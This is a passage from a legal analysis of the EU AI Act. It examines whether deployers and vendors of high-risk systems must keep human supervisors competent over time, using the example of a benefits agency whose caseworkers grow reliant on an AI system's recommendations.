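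The express continuing duty in Article 27(2) does little to show that Article 26(2) lacks one. The agency could argue that legislators wrote continuing duties expressly when they wanted them, but Article 27(2) limits the assessment to the first use of the system, so it needed a further rule to keep the assessment current. Article 26(2) has no such limit, so it needs no further rule to make its duty continue.

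The July 2026 amendments did not change Article 27(2). They allow deployers to refer to parts of their data protection assessments and require the AI Office, the Commission's AI department, to develop a template questionnaire. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a notice about the Commission's plans for 2026, lists guidance with such a template and separate guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers. If the questionnaire included a question about how a deployer keeps its supervisors competent, every deployer that used it would have to answer in writing.

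### The amended duty on AI literacy

The agency's best counterargument comes from Article 4, which concerns AI literacy and applies to AI systems generally, not only high-risk ones. The Act defines AI literacy as, roughly, the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities and risks. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act, including Article 4. When Laux and Ruschemeier published their article less than four months earlier, in July, they thought it rather unlikely that the Act would be amended soon.

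| Version of Article 4 | Who has the duty | What it requires | Mention of Article 26(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Act, 2024 | Providers and deployers | Measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy | None |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Commission and member states | Encourage companies to ensure a sufficient level | None |
| Council position, March 2026 | Commission and member states | Encourage companies to ensure a sufficient level | Separate paragraph recalls the specific duties on training and competence |
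| Parliament position, March 2026 | Providers and deployers | Measures to support the improvement of AI literacy, with no guarantee of any individual's level | None |
| Final text, July 2026 | Providers and deployers | Measures to support the development of AI literacy, with no guarantee of any individual's level | None |

The Commission's proposal would have removed the duty from companies altogether, and several institutions and governments objected. The EU's data protection authorities, EDPB and EDPS (2026), recommended keeping a duty on providers and deployers. According to Stieffatre's *EU27 propose new amendments to Omnibus on AI*, published by Agence Europe, Malta, Belgium, Spain and France recommended the same. Estonia suggested in written comments, collected in the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that governments should help companies with the duty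 rather than take it over.

The Council, which represents the member states, kept the Commission's approach but sought to clarify that competence duties for high-risk systems remained. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2026), an explanatory note for national delegations, stated that providers and deployers of high-risk systems "are still required to ensure AI competences" of the people who work with those systems. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a compromise draft of 12 February, added a paragraph 1a to Article 4 that refers to the specific obligations on training and competence that providers and deployers of high-risk systems have under Articles 17(1)(m) and 26(2). The draft recital stated that the softer literacy rule "in no way affects" the duty to ensure the competence of the relevant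 people.

The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March and the Parliament on 26 March, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). They reached a provisional agreement on 7 May that largely followed the Parliament's position on literacy. The negotiators' working table of 8 May, the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), marks paragraph 1a as deleted. The recital also no longer includes the sentence about Article 26(2).

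### Did lawmakers reject guaranteed competence?

The agency can build a respectable argument from this history. Legislators considered a duty to ensure a sufficient level of literacy and abandoned it as too burdensome. They added that companies do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". They also struck out a proposed sentence that would have protected Article 26(2) from this change. Under Recital 91 of the original Act, deployers should ensure that the people assigned to human oversight have the necessary competence, "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy". If literacy is part of competence and nobody has to guarantee a level of literacy, it would be strange if the agency had to guarantee a level of competence.

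A claimant has stronger arguments on most of these points. The disclaimer begins with the words "This obligation", so it limits only Article 4. The reasons the European Parliament and Council give in recital 8 of the amending regulation also concern a rule for everyone. They say that strict obligations would not suit "all types of providers and deployers" and would weigh most on smaller companies. That concern fits a shop that uses a chatbot to write product descriptions, but not an agency that decides who receives housing support, and Article 26(2) covers only high-risk systems. Recital 8 also describes literacy as something that people develop "in a lifelong learning manner", which hardly suggests that a single course is enough. Recital 2 presents the whole reform as one that clarifies and simplifies without reducing the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. A court that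 used the new Article 4 to weaken Article 26(2) would reduce that protection.

The deletion of paragraph 1a is ambiguous because the working table does not record the negotiators' reasons. The paragraph was useful in a draft that removed companies' literacy duty, because readers might have concluded that deployers no longer had to train anyone. It became less necessary once the negotiators gave companies a duty again. It also would not have created a new obligation, since it only pointed to existing ones. But the negotiators may have deleted it to avoid giving Article 26(2) extra emphasis. Courts also give more weight to an adopted text than to its drafts, so neither side should rely heavily on the deletion.

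The claimant does not need to prove that legislators left Article 26(2) untouched on purpose. It is still in force with its original wording, and it is up to the agency to explain why a change to a different article should alter its meaning. Legislators did have the opportunity to change Article 26(2), since they amended Articles 17, 25 and 27 and postponed the start of Article 26. They also added Article 2(13), which lets the Commission limit certain duties under Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for AI in some regulated products if product law already gives equivalent protection. The omission of Article 26 from that list is weak evidence of a deliberate choice, because product law mainly regulates manufacturers and would rarely duplicate a deployer's duty. Possibly nobody proposed to change Article 26(2) at all.

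Recital 91 also helps the claimant more than the agency. Under it, deployers "should ensure" that the people assigned to oversight have the necessary competence. This is closer to a lasting condition than the wording of Article 26(2). The reform did not change the recital, so an adequate level of literacy remains the standard for supervisors. The phrase "in particular" makes literacy only one part of competence. A caseworker can understand how the system works and why people trust it too much, and still not know how to count a lodger's rent. Article 4, in both its old and new forms, has little to do with knowledge of the benefit rules.

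The disclaimer in Article 4 does not contradict Article 26(2), because the two provisions regulate different things. Article 4 concerns what an employer must do for its staff. Under the new wording, the agency does not breach it merely because one employee learns little from a course. Article 26(2) concerns who may supervise a high-risk system. If the same employee cannot do the job, the agency does not have to bring her up to standard, but it must find someone else to supervise the system.

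The reform did weaken the claimant's case. Under the old Article 4, she could have argued that the agency also failed to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. Now the agency can answer that argument by showing that it took sensible measures. *EU AI Act* (2026), from the education platform AI Campus, describes the change as a pragmatic recalibration that leaves the duty mandatory. That is accurate for literacy courses, but a claim about lost competence now rests almost entirely on Article 26(2).

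### The agency in its third year

Suppose the agency installs its system in January 2028, when the high-risk duties already apply to it. By the end of 2030, most of its original caseworkers have done little except approve recommendations, and the vendor's instructions do not mention refresher training. The agency's obligations under Article 26(2) depend on how specific the supposed duty is.

If the agency learns that a caseworker can no longer tell a right decision from a wrong one, it must retrain her or remove her from the role. This duty is strongly implied and nearly express. An agency that knowingly leaves her in place is entrusting oversight to someone who does not "have" the necessary competence, even if she had it in 2028.

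The duty to check whether caseworkers are still competent is also strongly implied for this agency, although a cautious court could place it one step lower. The AI now does the work that used to reveal caseworkers' mistakes, so without checks the agency would rarely discover a problem until claimants complained. Monitoring the system, as Article 26(5) requires, would not be enough, because the system can work exactly as the vendor intended while its supervisors forget the rules. For an organisation whose staff still do the same work unaided for much of the week, a duty to run separate checks is only weakly implied, because ordinary management would usually reveal a loss of skill.

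A duty to give every caseworker regular practice is weakly implied. It serves the provision's purpose, but Article 26(3) leaves the agency free to choose other means, such as recruiting people who already have the skill. The argument for the duty grows stronger as the use of AI spreads. If every benefits agency in the country uses a similar system, few experienced caseworkers will be left to recruit, and practice may be the only way to have competent supervisors. If the vendor's instructions prescribe practice, the duty is express.

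Nothing in Article 26(2) requires a set number of unaided claims each month, an annual examination or a minimum score. Article 26(3) weighs against implying such requirements because it preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities for human oversight.

Even the general duty does not cover every workplace with high-risk AI. The 2026 reform moved machinery into the group of products, already including aircraft and vehicles, to which most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Commission must add the Act's design requirements, including human oversight, to the machinery rules by August 2028, so manufacturers will have to build AI-controlled machines that people can oversee. But the list of provisions to add does not include Article 26, so a factory owner who lets operators' skills fade will not breach Article 26(2). Any duty to keep operators competent will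 have to come from other law, such as the rules on safety at work.

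## Do quality management rules cover the people who supervise the system?

Article 26(2) makes the benefits agency responsible for having competent supervisors. Article 17 separately requires the vendor to run a quality management system that ensures compliance with the Act. The Act requires human oversight, so a claimant might argue that a vendor's quality management system is defective if its customers' caseworkers can no longer do the work they supervise. That argument fails against a vendor that sells to an independent agency, although the vendor must still take some account of the caseworkers. It mostly succeeds against an agency that builds its own system.

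### The parts of Article 17 that concern people

Article 17(1) lists thirteen elements of a quality management system, which the provider has to set out in written policies, procedures and instructions. Most of them concern the product, such as design control, testing and data management. Five have some bearing on people:

- (g) the risk management system under Article 9, in which the provider identifies risks and chooses measures against them;
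- (h) post-market monitoring under Article 72, through which the provider may learn that supervisors are missing errors;
- (j) communication with authorities, customers and other interested parties;
- (l) resource management, including measures to secure supplies;
- (m) an accountability framework, which sets out what management and other staff are responsible for under all the other points.

Resource management would normally include having enough qualified people, although the text's only example is security of supply. Point (m) covers who is responsible for what and does not mention competence. The Council nevertheless treated it as a competence rule during the 2026 reform, in a paragraph it wanted to add to Article 4 that cited point (m) for providers and Article 26(2) for deployers. That pairing helps the vendor because it suggests that each organisation is responsible for its own people.

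Article 17 binds only providers, and the "staff" in point (m) are the provider's staff. A claimant therefore cannot use Article 17 to complain that the agency has no quality management system. Some providers can also meet most of Article 17 by following other rules. For example, a bank that builds its own credit-scoring system can do so by complying with financial rules on internal governance, but it still needs the Act's risk management, monitoring and incident reporting.

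### What the vendor must assume about the caseworkers

The claimant's best link between Article 17 and the caseworkers is risk management. Article 9 requires the vendor to identify reasonably foreseeable risks throughout the system's life and to keep the remaining risk acceptable. Under Article 9(5), the vendor should design risks out where technically feasible, control those it cannot remove, and give deployers information and, "where appropriate", training. The vendor must also consider the knowledge, experience, education and training it can expect the deployer to have. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

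Suppose the vendor's risk file lists wrongful refusals as a risk and relies on the caseworkers' review to make that risk acceptable. The review works only if caseworkers can recognise a wrong refusal. The system takes away the work that taught them to do so, and the vendor knows this, because the agency bought the system to save that work. Since Article 9 describes a continuous process, the vendor cannot assume that the caseworkers will stay as skilled as they were on the day of the sale. It must have some reason to think that the review will still work when they are out of practice, or add another measure.

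The vendor could answer that it is entitled to expect its customers to obey the law, and that Article 26(2) already requires them to use competent supervisors. This is a good answer if an agency appoints unqualified people, but a weaker one if the vendor's own product gradually makes the supervisors less skilled and the agency may not notice.

Article 9(3) limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's development or design, or through adequate technical information. The vendor could also argue that this excludes the risk of another organisation's employees forgetting how to check recommendations. But the vendor could reduce that risk through design, for example by having the system hide its recommendation on one claim in twenty until the caseworker has entered her own decision. Instructions warning that people who only approve recommendations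 may lose the ability to check them could also help. Article 9(3) therefore excludes some measures, such as inspecting the agency's rotas, but not the risk itself.

The vendor could also point to the mixed evidence on deskilling, but a risk can be foreseeable before anyone has proved how often it occurs.

A single course may not be enough to meet the duty to train deployers, because trained staff leave. If the vendor runs a two-day course when the agency installs the system, and half the attendees leave within three years, the course protects fewer claimants each year. A vendor that counted the course among its risk measures would have to keep offering it or find a substitute. The course would also cover the system but not benefits law, in which the vendor may have no experts.

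### Where the vendor's authority ends

The vendor cannot set the caseworkers' hours, order them to practise or remove someone who fails a test, and the agency has good reasons, such as its employees' privacy, not to share individual scores. An implied duty to keep the caseworkers competent would make the vendor liable for failing to do something it has no power to do. It would also duplicate Article 26(2), which gives that duty to the organisation that can perform it.

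Article 14(3)(b) supports this division because the deployer carries out the measures that the provider identifies. But if the provider learns that most of its customers skip the exercises its instructions prescribe, it can no longer rely on those exercises in its risk file and has to choose another measure.

A vendor could gain more control by contract, for example by suspending the licence of an agency that does not hold the exercises. Article 17 does not require such terms, and a vendor competing for public contracts has little reason to propose them. Changing the system's design is more promising because it does not depend on authority over anyone. If the system regularly requires caseworkers to enter their own decision before they see its output, they practise during ordinary use. But this takes time, and the agency bought the system to save time, so it may prefer a competitor's product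 without this step.

### What EN 18286 requires

The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286, the European standard on quality management under the AI Act. The law firm CMS dates the draft to 30 October 2025 in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted the final version on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. It has applied since 14 October 2026.

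CEN-CENELEC's consultation draft *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025) defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". This definition would help a claimant, because a caseworker who holds a certificate but can no longer work out an entitlement does not meet it. Clause 7.2 requires the provider to determine which competences its personnel need, ensure they have them, and take action to acquire any that are missing. The provider must also evaluate whether that action worked, keep evidence of competence, and document how it establishes and validates competences.

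But the clause covers only "personnel doing work under its control". The agency's caseworkers work under the agency's control, so the vendor can comply without knowing anything about them. The phrase does cover some people who aren't employees. Under the draft, a provider remains responsible for work it outsources. If the vendor also sold a checking service in which its own contractors reviewed recommendations, the clause would cover those contractors. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), the British standards body's summary of the final version, lists competence among the subjects covered, but the committee may have changed details of the clause after the consultation.

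The draft says little about deployers' supervisors. If a provider needs the deployer's help to monitor a system, it must put any monitoring requirements necessary to reduce risk in the instructions. It must then also *consider* recommending the technical competence needed for monitoring, but it could decide against this and still comply. Even if the provider made the recommendation, it would cover the ability to monitor software, not the ability to decide a benefits claim.

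The rules cover suppliers much more closely than customers. The provider must set criteria for selecting suppliers, monitor their performance and re-evaluate them, and it should tell them what qualifications their staff need. There is no similar clause for customers. This makes commercial sense, since a provider can drop a supplier whose staff are not good enough but will rarely drop a customer for the same reason.

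The standard treats human oversight as a property of the product. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) lists oversight among the standard's subjects, and the draft requires the provider to set requirements for it that can be verified or validated. A careful vendor might therefore ask experienced caseworkers to find planted errors before it releases the system. This would test the interface well, but it would not show how the same people perform after three years of approving recommendations.

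### Does EN 18286 create a presumption of compliance with Article 17?

A provider that follows a cited standard is presumed to comply, so it does not have to prove from scratch that it meets the legal requirement, and an authority that disagrees must explain why the standard was not enough. The difficulty with EN 18286 is that it addresses Article 17, which is in Section 3 of Chapter III, while Article 40(1) grants the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15).

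In its 2025 request to the standards bodies, the European Commission described the presumption of conformity narrowly, as covering the "essential requirements set out in Articles 9 to 15". The draft of EN 18286 is inconsistent about the presumption's scope. An annex matches the draft's clauses to almost every part of Article 17, and to Article 72, and claims a presumption of conformity with the "corresponding essential requirements". But elsewhere the draft defines the essential requirements as those in Section 2, which contains neither article. In a webinar on the standard, BSI (2026) called certification "one potential avenue for presumed conformity", while CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* offers companies only a "clearer route" to demonstrating conformity, especially with Article 17.

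The case for a presumption is that the Commission requested the standard and published its reference. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it publishes a reference only after reviewing the standard and assessing it positively. A provider could argue that these steps would have little purpose if publication had no legal effect on Article 17, the article the standard was written for.

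The case against a presumption is stronger, because it rests on the text of the Act. Article 40(1) expressly extends the presumption to certain obligations for general-purpose AI models, so the legislators knew how to go beyond Section 2. The presumption also applies to AI *systems* that conform to a standard, whereas a quality management system is a feature of an organisation. The Commission cannot widen a presumption in the Act by publishing a reference. The dispute may matter little in practice, since few authorities would fault a provider for following a standard the Commission has approved. It will also rarely arise for a system like the agency's, because the provider assesses its own compliance and no outside body has to audit its quality management system.

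Even on the most generous view of Article 40(1), a vendor's certificate would not be evidence that the agency's caseworkers are competent to supervise the system. The draft's annex links resource management to the clauses on resources and suppliers, and the accountability framework to the clause on roles. It does not list the competence clause or mention Article 26.

### The draft standard on human oversight

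When CEN and CENELEC drafted EN 18286, they planned to cover human oversight in the same standard as logging and transparency. Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and invited comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Because prEN 18229-3 is still a draft, nobody can yet rely on it for a presumption of compliance.

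The draft standard sets out terms, concepts, requirements and guidance for human oversight in any sector. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. That includes the vendor, and an agency that builds a system for its own use, but not an agency that only buys one. A requirement on competence or effectiveness in the standard could therefore oblige the vendor to state what a supervisor needs to know, or to test the controls with people who know that much, but it could not oblige an agency that only buys the system to retrain anyone.

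The standard will still matter more to supervisors than EN 18286, because Article 14 is in Section 2 and the presumption clearly applies to it. If the final version requires vendors to deal with loss of practice, a vendor that does nothing about it will have to show in some other way that its oversight measures are adequate. If the final version omits the subject, vendors will argue that they have done everything Article 14 requires. A claimant could reply that the presumption extends only as far as the standard covers the requirement, so the omission would not show that a vendor has complied.

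EN 18286 was cited in the Official Journal a little under a year after its draft was published. At the same pace, the human oversight standard would be cited in July 2027, about four months before the high-risk duties begin to apply to benefits systems. Serious disagreement over the comments could easily use up those four months.

Two related drafts are unlikely to fill the gap. The draft standard on AI risk management, CEN-CENELEC (2026), has a clause headed "Competence of personnel", but that clause directly follows those on the provider's management and probably concerns the provider's risk managers. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) announces ISO/IEC 42105, an international text on overseeing AI systems. As guidance, it would impose no requirements on the agency.

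### A standard that the agency can adopt

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Both organisations that develop AI and those that use it can adopt the standard, so the limit that defeats the claimant under EN 18286 does not apply. Its competence clause also covers people who work under the organisation's control, here the caseworkers.

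An agency that adopts the standard must determine what competence its supervisors need, which for this system includes being able to work out an entitlement when a claimant has a lodger. It must ensure that they are competent on the basis of education, training or experience. If they are not, it must take action and evaluate whether the action worked. It must also keep documents as evidence of their competence.

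The clause supports maintaining competence up to a point. The agency has to ensure competence for as long as people do the work, and it has to reassess what they need to know when the benefit rules change. But the clause sets no pass mark, and an auditor may accept a degree and ten years of experience as sufficient, although studies of pilots suggest that recent practice is a better guide to competence than a long career. The duty to evaluate also covers only actions the agency has taken, so if it assumes that its experienced caseworkers are still competent and does nothing, it has nothing to evaluate.

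A voluntary standard can acquire legal force indirectly. Suppose a claimant loses her home after a wrongful refusal and sues the agency for negligence under national law. The court could use a published standard that similar agencies follow as evidence of what a careful agency would have done. The agency's own paperwork may be more damaging. If it obtained certification, wrote a procedure for retraining supervisors and then ignored that procedure, the claimant can show that the agency knew what care required. A ministry or an insurer could also make certification a condition of funding or cover, which would make the standard a contractual duty.

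This effect has limits. The standard is weak evidence of normal practice if few agencies have adopted it. An agency can follow it and still be negligent by overlooking an obvious danger, or take equally good precautions without following it. ISO/IEC 42001 is also not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it creates no presumption of compliance with Article 26.

### The vendor, the agency and the agency that builds its own system

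The argument fails against the vendor but is much stronger against an agency that commissions its own system and is therefore both provider and deployer. Its caseworkers are personnel under its control. Under the draft of EN 18286, an in-house system for internal use counts as put into service, so clause 7.2 applies to everyone whose work affects the agency's quality objectives. These are its measurable goals for meeting the law throughout the system's life, and the caseworkers' review clearly affects them. The agency can also order its staff to practise, so it cannot claim that only someone else can provide the remedy.

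The agency could object that Article 17 binds it only as a provider. The draft partly supports this objection, since it describes quality as compliance with the requirements "that apply to providers", and Article 26(2) applies to deployers. But Articles 9 and 14 do apply to providers. If the agency's risk file relies on review by its own caseworkers, the agency cannot assume that another organisation is keeping them competent.

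| Organisation | Supposed duty under the quality management rules | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Consider the knowledge and training it can expect of the agency's supervisors | Express, in Article 9(5) |
| Vendor | Address the loss of practice that its system causes, through design or information | Strongly implied if the supervisors' own judgement is the main safeguard, otherwise weakly implied |
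| Vendor | Test the agency's supervisors or keep them competent | Not required |
| Agency that buys the system | Run a quality management system that covers its supervisors | Not required, although Article 26(2) still applies |
| Agency that is both provider and deployer | Have a documented process for keeping its supervisors competent | Strongly implied |
| Agency that is both provider and deployer | Set a fixed number of practice hours or an annual examination | Not required |

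The documented process could make the duty much easier to enforce. To show that an agency has breached Article 26(2), an authority needs evidence that particular supervisors are no longer competent, or that the agency never checked. If the agency built the system itself, the authority can first ask for its written procedure. Not having one would itself breach Article 17, even if every caseworker could still decide a claim correctly. An agency that bought the same system from a vendor would have no such procedure, and Article 17 would not require one.

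## Does post-market monitoring have to track how well people supervise?

Article 72 requires the vendor to keep monitoring the system's performance after the sale, for as long as customers use it. If this monitoring has to cover the caseworkers' ability to catch mistakes, the vendor will learn of a decline that the agency may overlook and that no individual claimant could detect.

Article 72 does not mention supervisors, so a claimant has to build the duty from cross-references. The European Commission's *Article 72* page, which has the text as amended in July 2026, supports this argument:

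1. Under Article 72(2), the vendor must collect and analyse data that allow it to evaluate the system's continuous compliance with Section 2 of Chapter III.
2. Section 2 contains Article 14 on human oversight.
3. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use.
4. The vendor therefore needs data on whether people can do so.

Nobody can dispute the cross-references. The dispute is about whether data on caseworkers tell the vendor anything about the *system's* compliance.

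### Does "performance" include the caseworker?

Article 72(2) requires data "on the performance of high-risk AI systems". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose", and the 2026 reform did not change this definition. The vendor can argue that performance concerns the software, such as how often its recommendations are right, and that a caseworker's memory of the income rules is not an ability of the AI system.

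This argument is harder to sustain because the definition of intended purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use" that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If a provider sells a system that recommends decisions for a caseworker to check, that check is one of the conditions under which the system is supposed to work.

The rest of Article 72(2) helps the claimant more. The data must also allow the vendor to evaluate compliance with all of Section 2, which covers record-keeping, transparency and human oversight as well as accuracy. Accuracy figures alone cannot show whether a system still meets the other requirements, so the vendor's narrow reading would leave much of the sentence without effect.

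Article 72(2) did not need to mention the system's interaction with people separately, because Article 14 already brings them in. This answers the vendor's other argument from the wording, which is that Article 72(2) requires monitoring to analyse, where relevant, the system's interaction with other AI systems but has no such sentence about people.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), takes the broad view in a non-binding guide to post-market monitoring. It suggests periodic checks that a system still meets the requirements of Section 2, including human oversight. But the user indicators it lists are counts of logins, requests and clicks and the time between interactions, not how often users override the system or how many errors they catch. A vendor could track everything on the guide's list and still not know whether anyone was checking the recommendations properly.

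### A design duty that depends on use

Article 14 governs design, and a caseworker who forgets how to count a lodger's rent does not make the screen worse. The vendor could therefore argue that it complied with Article 14 at release and will keep complying until it changes the software.

That would make "continuous compliance" almost meaningless for human oversight. Article 72 assumes that a system can stop meeting the requirements after its release, and Article 14(3) ties the oversight measures to the context of use. That context changes when people who have never decided a claim replace experienced caseworkers. A screen that shows only the recommendation and a confidence score may be enough for an experienced caseworker, who knows what to look up, but useless to a new one who doesn't.

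Monitoring is also the only way to find out whether a decline in supervision comes from the design or from the customer. Suppose ten agencies use the same system, and caseworkers at one of them miss more errors in the second year. The likely cause is something at that agency, such as high staff turnover. If caseworkers miss more errors at all ten, the system is probably the cause. Each agency sees only its own figures, but the vendor can compare them.

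A failure of supervision does not prove that the design breaches Article 14. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance were attributable to automation bias. The paper describes this as a failure that Article 14(4)(b) anticipates but cannot prevent. A vendor could fairly say that no screen design would have prevented all of those errors, but a duty to collect data does not depend on every missed error being the vendor's fault.

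It is harder to say how good supervision has to be. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that there is no agreed standard of "safe enough" for setting a threshold, and that the effectiveness of oversight depends on technical, individual and contextual factors. The vendor can still monitor changes in supervision without a legal threshold. If it assumed in its risk file that caseworkers catch four in five wrong recommendations, it can check whether they still do.

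### Who has to supply the data?

Under Article 72(2), the vendor's data "may be provided by deployers" or come from elsewhere. The agency could read "may" to mean that its own contribution is voluntary, which is probably right as far as Article 72 goes. The vendor's monitoring system, however, "shall actively and systematically collect" the data, so "may" gives the vendor a choice only about where the data come from.

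How much the vendor can see depends on the installation. If it hosts the system, it can record every recommendation and override. If the agency runs the system on its own servers, the vendor may see nothing unless the contract gives it access or the agency chooses to. The vendor could run tests with caseworkers recruited elsewhere, but those people would not have spent two years approving this system's recommendations.

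Article 26(5) requires the agency to monitor how the system operates, following the vendor's instructions, and to pass relevant information to the vendor "in accordance with Article 72". Each article leaves it to the other to specify what the agency should send. The most natural reading is that the agency must pass on anything it learns that bears on compliance, but does not have to run studies for the vendor. If it discovers that its caseworkers miss most wrong refusals, a duty to tell the vendor is strongly implied. If the vendor wants regular figures, it can ask for them in the instructions, which determine what the agency monitors.

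### When overrides fall from 8 to 3.2 percent

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of recommendations that caseworkers reject. If it falls from 8 percent in the system's first year to 3.2 percent in the third, the vendor will be inclined to conclude that the AI needs less correction.

If caseworkers never reject a correct recommendation, the override rate is the AI's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that caseworkers catch. In the first year, the AI was wrong in 10 percent of cases and caseworkers caught 80 percent of its errors, which gives 8 percent. Two quite different third years give 3.2 percent. Per 10,000 claims, the figures are:

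| | Wrong recommendations | Share caught | Overrides | Wrong decisions sent out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 200 |
| Third year, better AI | 400 | 80% | 320 | 80 |
| Third year, weaker supervision | 1,000 | 32% | 320 | 680 |

The override log is the same in both third years, but 80 people receive a wrong decision in one and 680 in the other. An AI that is wrong 6.4 percent of the time, with caseworkers who catch half its errors, would also produce a 3.2 percent override rate. The log shows only that the AI is wrong in at least 3.2 percent of cases.

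Checking the software's update history would help a little. AESIA advises particular care when a system's metrics improve although nobody has changed the system. It is concerned that decisions based on a system's output can influence the data later used to measure it, but the advice also applies here. If the vendor has not updated the model and the mix of claims is the same, an error rate that falls from 10 to 4 percent needs an explanation.

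The most useful extra data would come from the claims that caseworkers approved. The agency could draw 300 at random and have experienced staff decide them again from the file, without seeing the recommendation. If the AI has improved, about 0.8 percent of approved claims are wrong, so the sample should contain two or three errors. If supervision has weakened, about 7 percent are wrong, and the sample should contain about 21. Even a small agency could do this within a few weeks. However, the reviewers must be able to decide the claims correctly, and an agency whose caseworkers have all lost that skill would have to find reviewers elsewhere.

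AESIA suggests a related method for a system that recommends staff for promotion. The company puts some employees through the old manual procedure and compares the results with what the system would have recommended. In the benefits agency, caseworkers would decide some claims without the AI, and the agency would estimate the AI's error rate from the comparison. But if the same out-of-practice caseworkers decide those claims, the agency cannot tell from a disagreement whether the caseworker or the AI was wrong.

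Other signs are easier to obtain but less conclusive:

- Appeals should rise if more wrong refusals go out. But *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against judging an objection process by the number of cases, since people may not know the procedure or may fear the consequences of using it. Nobody appeals against a benefit granted by mistake.
- The time caseworkers spend on each claim should fall if they check less, but it also falls if the vendor improves the screen.
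- The reasons they give for overrides can show which errors they still recognise. If nobody has mentioned lodgers since the rules changed, that is worth investigating.

A hospital example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) combines signals of this kind, such as clusters of overrides, processing times and near-miss reports. Senior clinicians review them weekly or monthly, and after an incident or a software update. They have to work out whether a change comes from the model, the data, the interface, or organisational causes such as workload and insufficient training. Organisational causes include most of what could go wrong at the agency.

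The override rate becomes even less informative once caseworkers sometimes reject correct recommendations. Suppose they catch only 32 percent of errors but also reject about one in nineteen correct recommendations. If the AI is still wrong in 10 percent of cases, the override rate is about 8 percent, the same as in the first year, although supervision is much worse. *Just AI Governance* recommends reviewing individual cases as well as correction rates, because a high correction rate does not by itself show good oversight.

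Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a bare record of actions also cannot show whether a human was able to intervene, because that depends on whether they had the authority and enough time when the decision was made. He supports this with constructed cases and had not yet reported results from his planned experiment. An approval in the agency's log could come from a careful caseworker or from one with forty seconds per claim.

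The example also gives the claimant a better legal argument than the one from Article 14. Section 2 also requires accuracy, so the vendor must be able to tell whether its system is still accurate. It cannot tell from overrides, because caseworkers do not override the errors they miss. It therefore needs an independent estimate of the AI's error rate. With that estimate and a record of which errors caseworkers rejected, it can calculate the share they catch. Even a vendor that believes supervision is entirely its customer's responsibility therefore has to collect nearly all the data that would reveal a decline in how well caseworkers supervise.

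### What the agency has to watch

Article 26(5) requires the agency to monitor "the operation of the high-risk AI system", which most naturally means the software. The paragraph only weakly implies a duty to monitor the caseworkers, and Article 26(2) gives the agency a stronger reason to check them.

A decline in supervision can still oblige the agency to stop using the system. If the agency has reason to consider that use *in accordance with the instructions* may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. If the instructions say only that a caseworker must review each recommendation, out-of-practice caseworkers can follow them and still let hundreds of wrong refusals go out, so the duty to suspend may apply. If the instructions require a caseworker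 who can calculate the entitlement herself, the agency is no longer following them. The duty to suspend, as worded, then does not apply, but the agency is in breach of Article 26(1) and must still stop using the system or find better supervisors.

Under Article 26(5), a bank or other financial institution that is subject to EU rules on internal governance fulfils its duty to monitor as a deployer by complying with those rules. The exception refers to "the monitoring obligation", so a bank should still have to suspend a dangerous system and report a serious incident. Article 72(4) also lets a bank that builds its own credit-scoring system fold the provider's post-market monitoring into an existing plan, but only if the result gives an equivalent level of protection. Article 26(5) has no such condition for deployers.

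Neither Article 26(5) nor Article 72(2) requires police and other law enforcement authorities to share "sensitive operational data". The Act limits this term to data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. That clearly covers the file of a live investigation but probably not the proportion of false matches that officers rejected last year, so the exception should not prevent a vendor from learning how well officers supervise its system.

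### Limits on monitoring caseworkers

An override count for a named caseworker is personal data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the agency needs a legal basis for collecting it, must tell her about it, and may not collect more data or keep it longer than the purpose requires. If the agency collects the count to check supervision, it cannot freely reuse it to set her pay.

These rules affect the vendor and the agency differently. The vendor can usually tell from group figures whether people can oversee its system. AESIA notes that providers can apply user indicators to all users together or to each user, but a vendor would struggle to explain why it needs names. Even group figures can identify people in an office with only two or three caseworkers, so the agency may have to combine figures from several offices. The agency needs individual results, however, because Article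 26(2) concerns the competence of the particular people it assigns. It can limit the intrusion by using short, announced exercises instead of recording everything its caseworkers do.

Data protection law also affects how long evidence lasts, because it can override the six-month minimum for keeping logs under Article 26(6). If the agency deletes the first year's logs and keeps nothing else, it won't be able to detect a decline over two years. Monthly totals without names would preserve the comparison with little risk to privacy.

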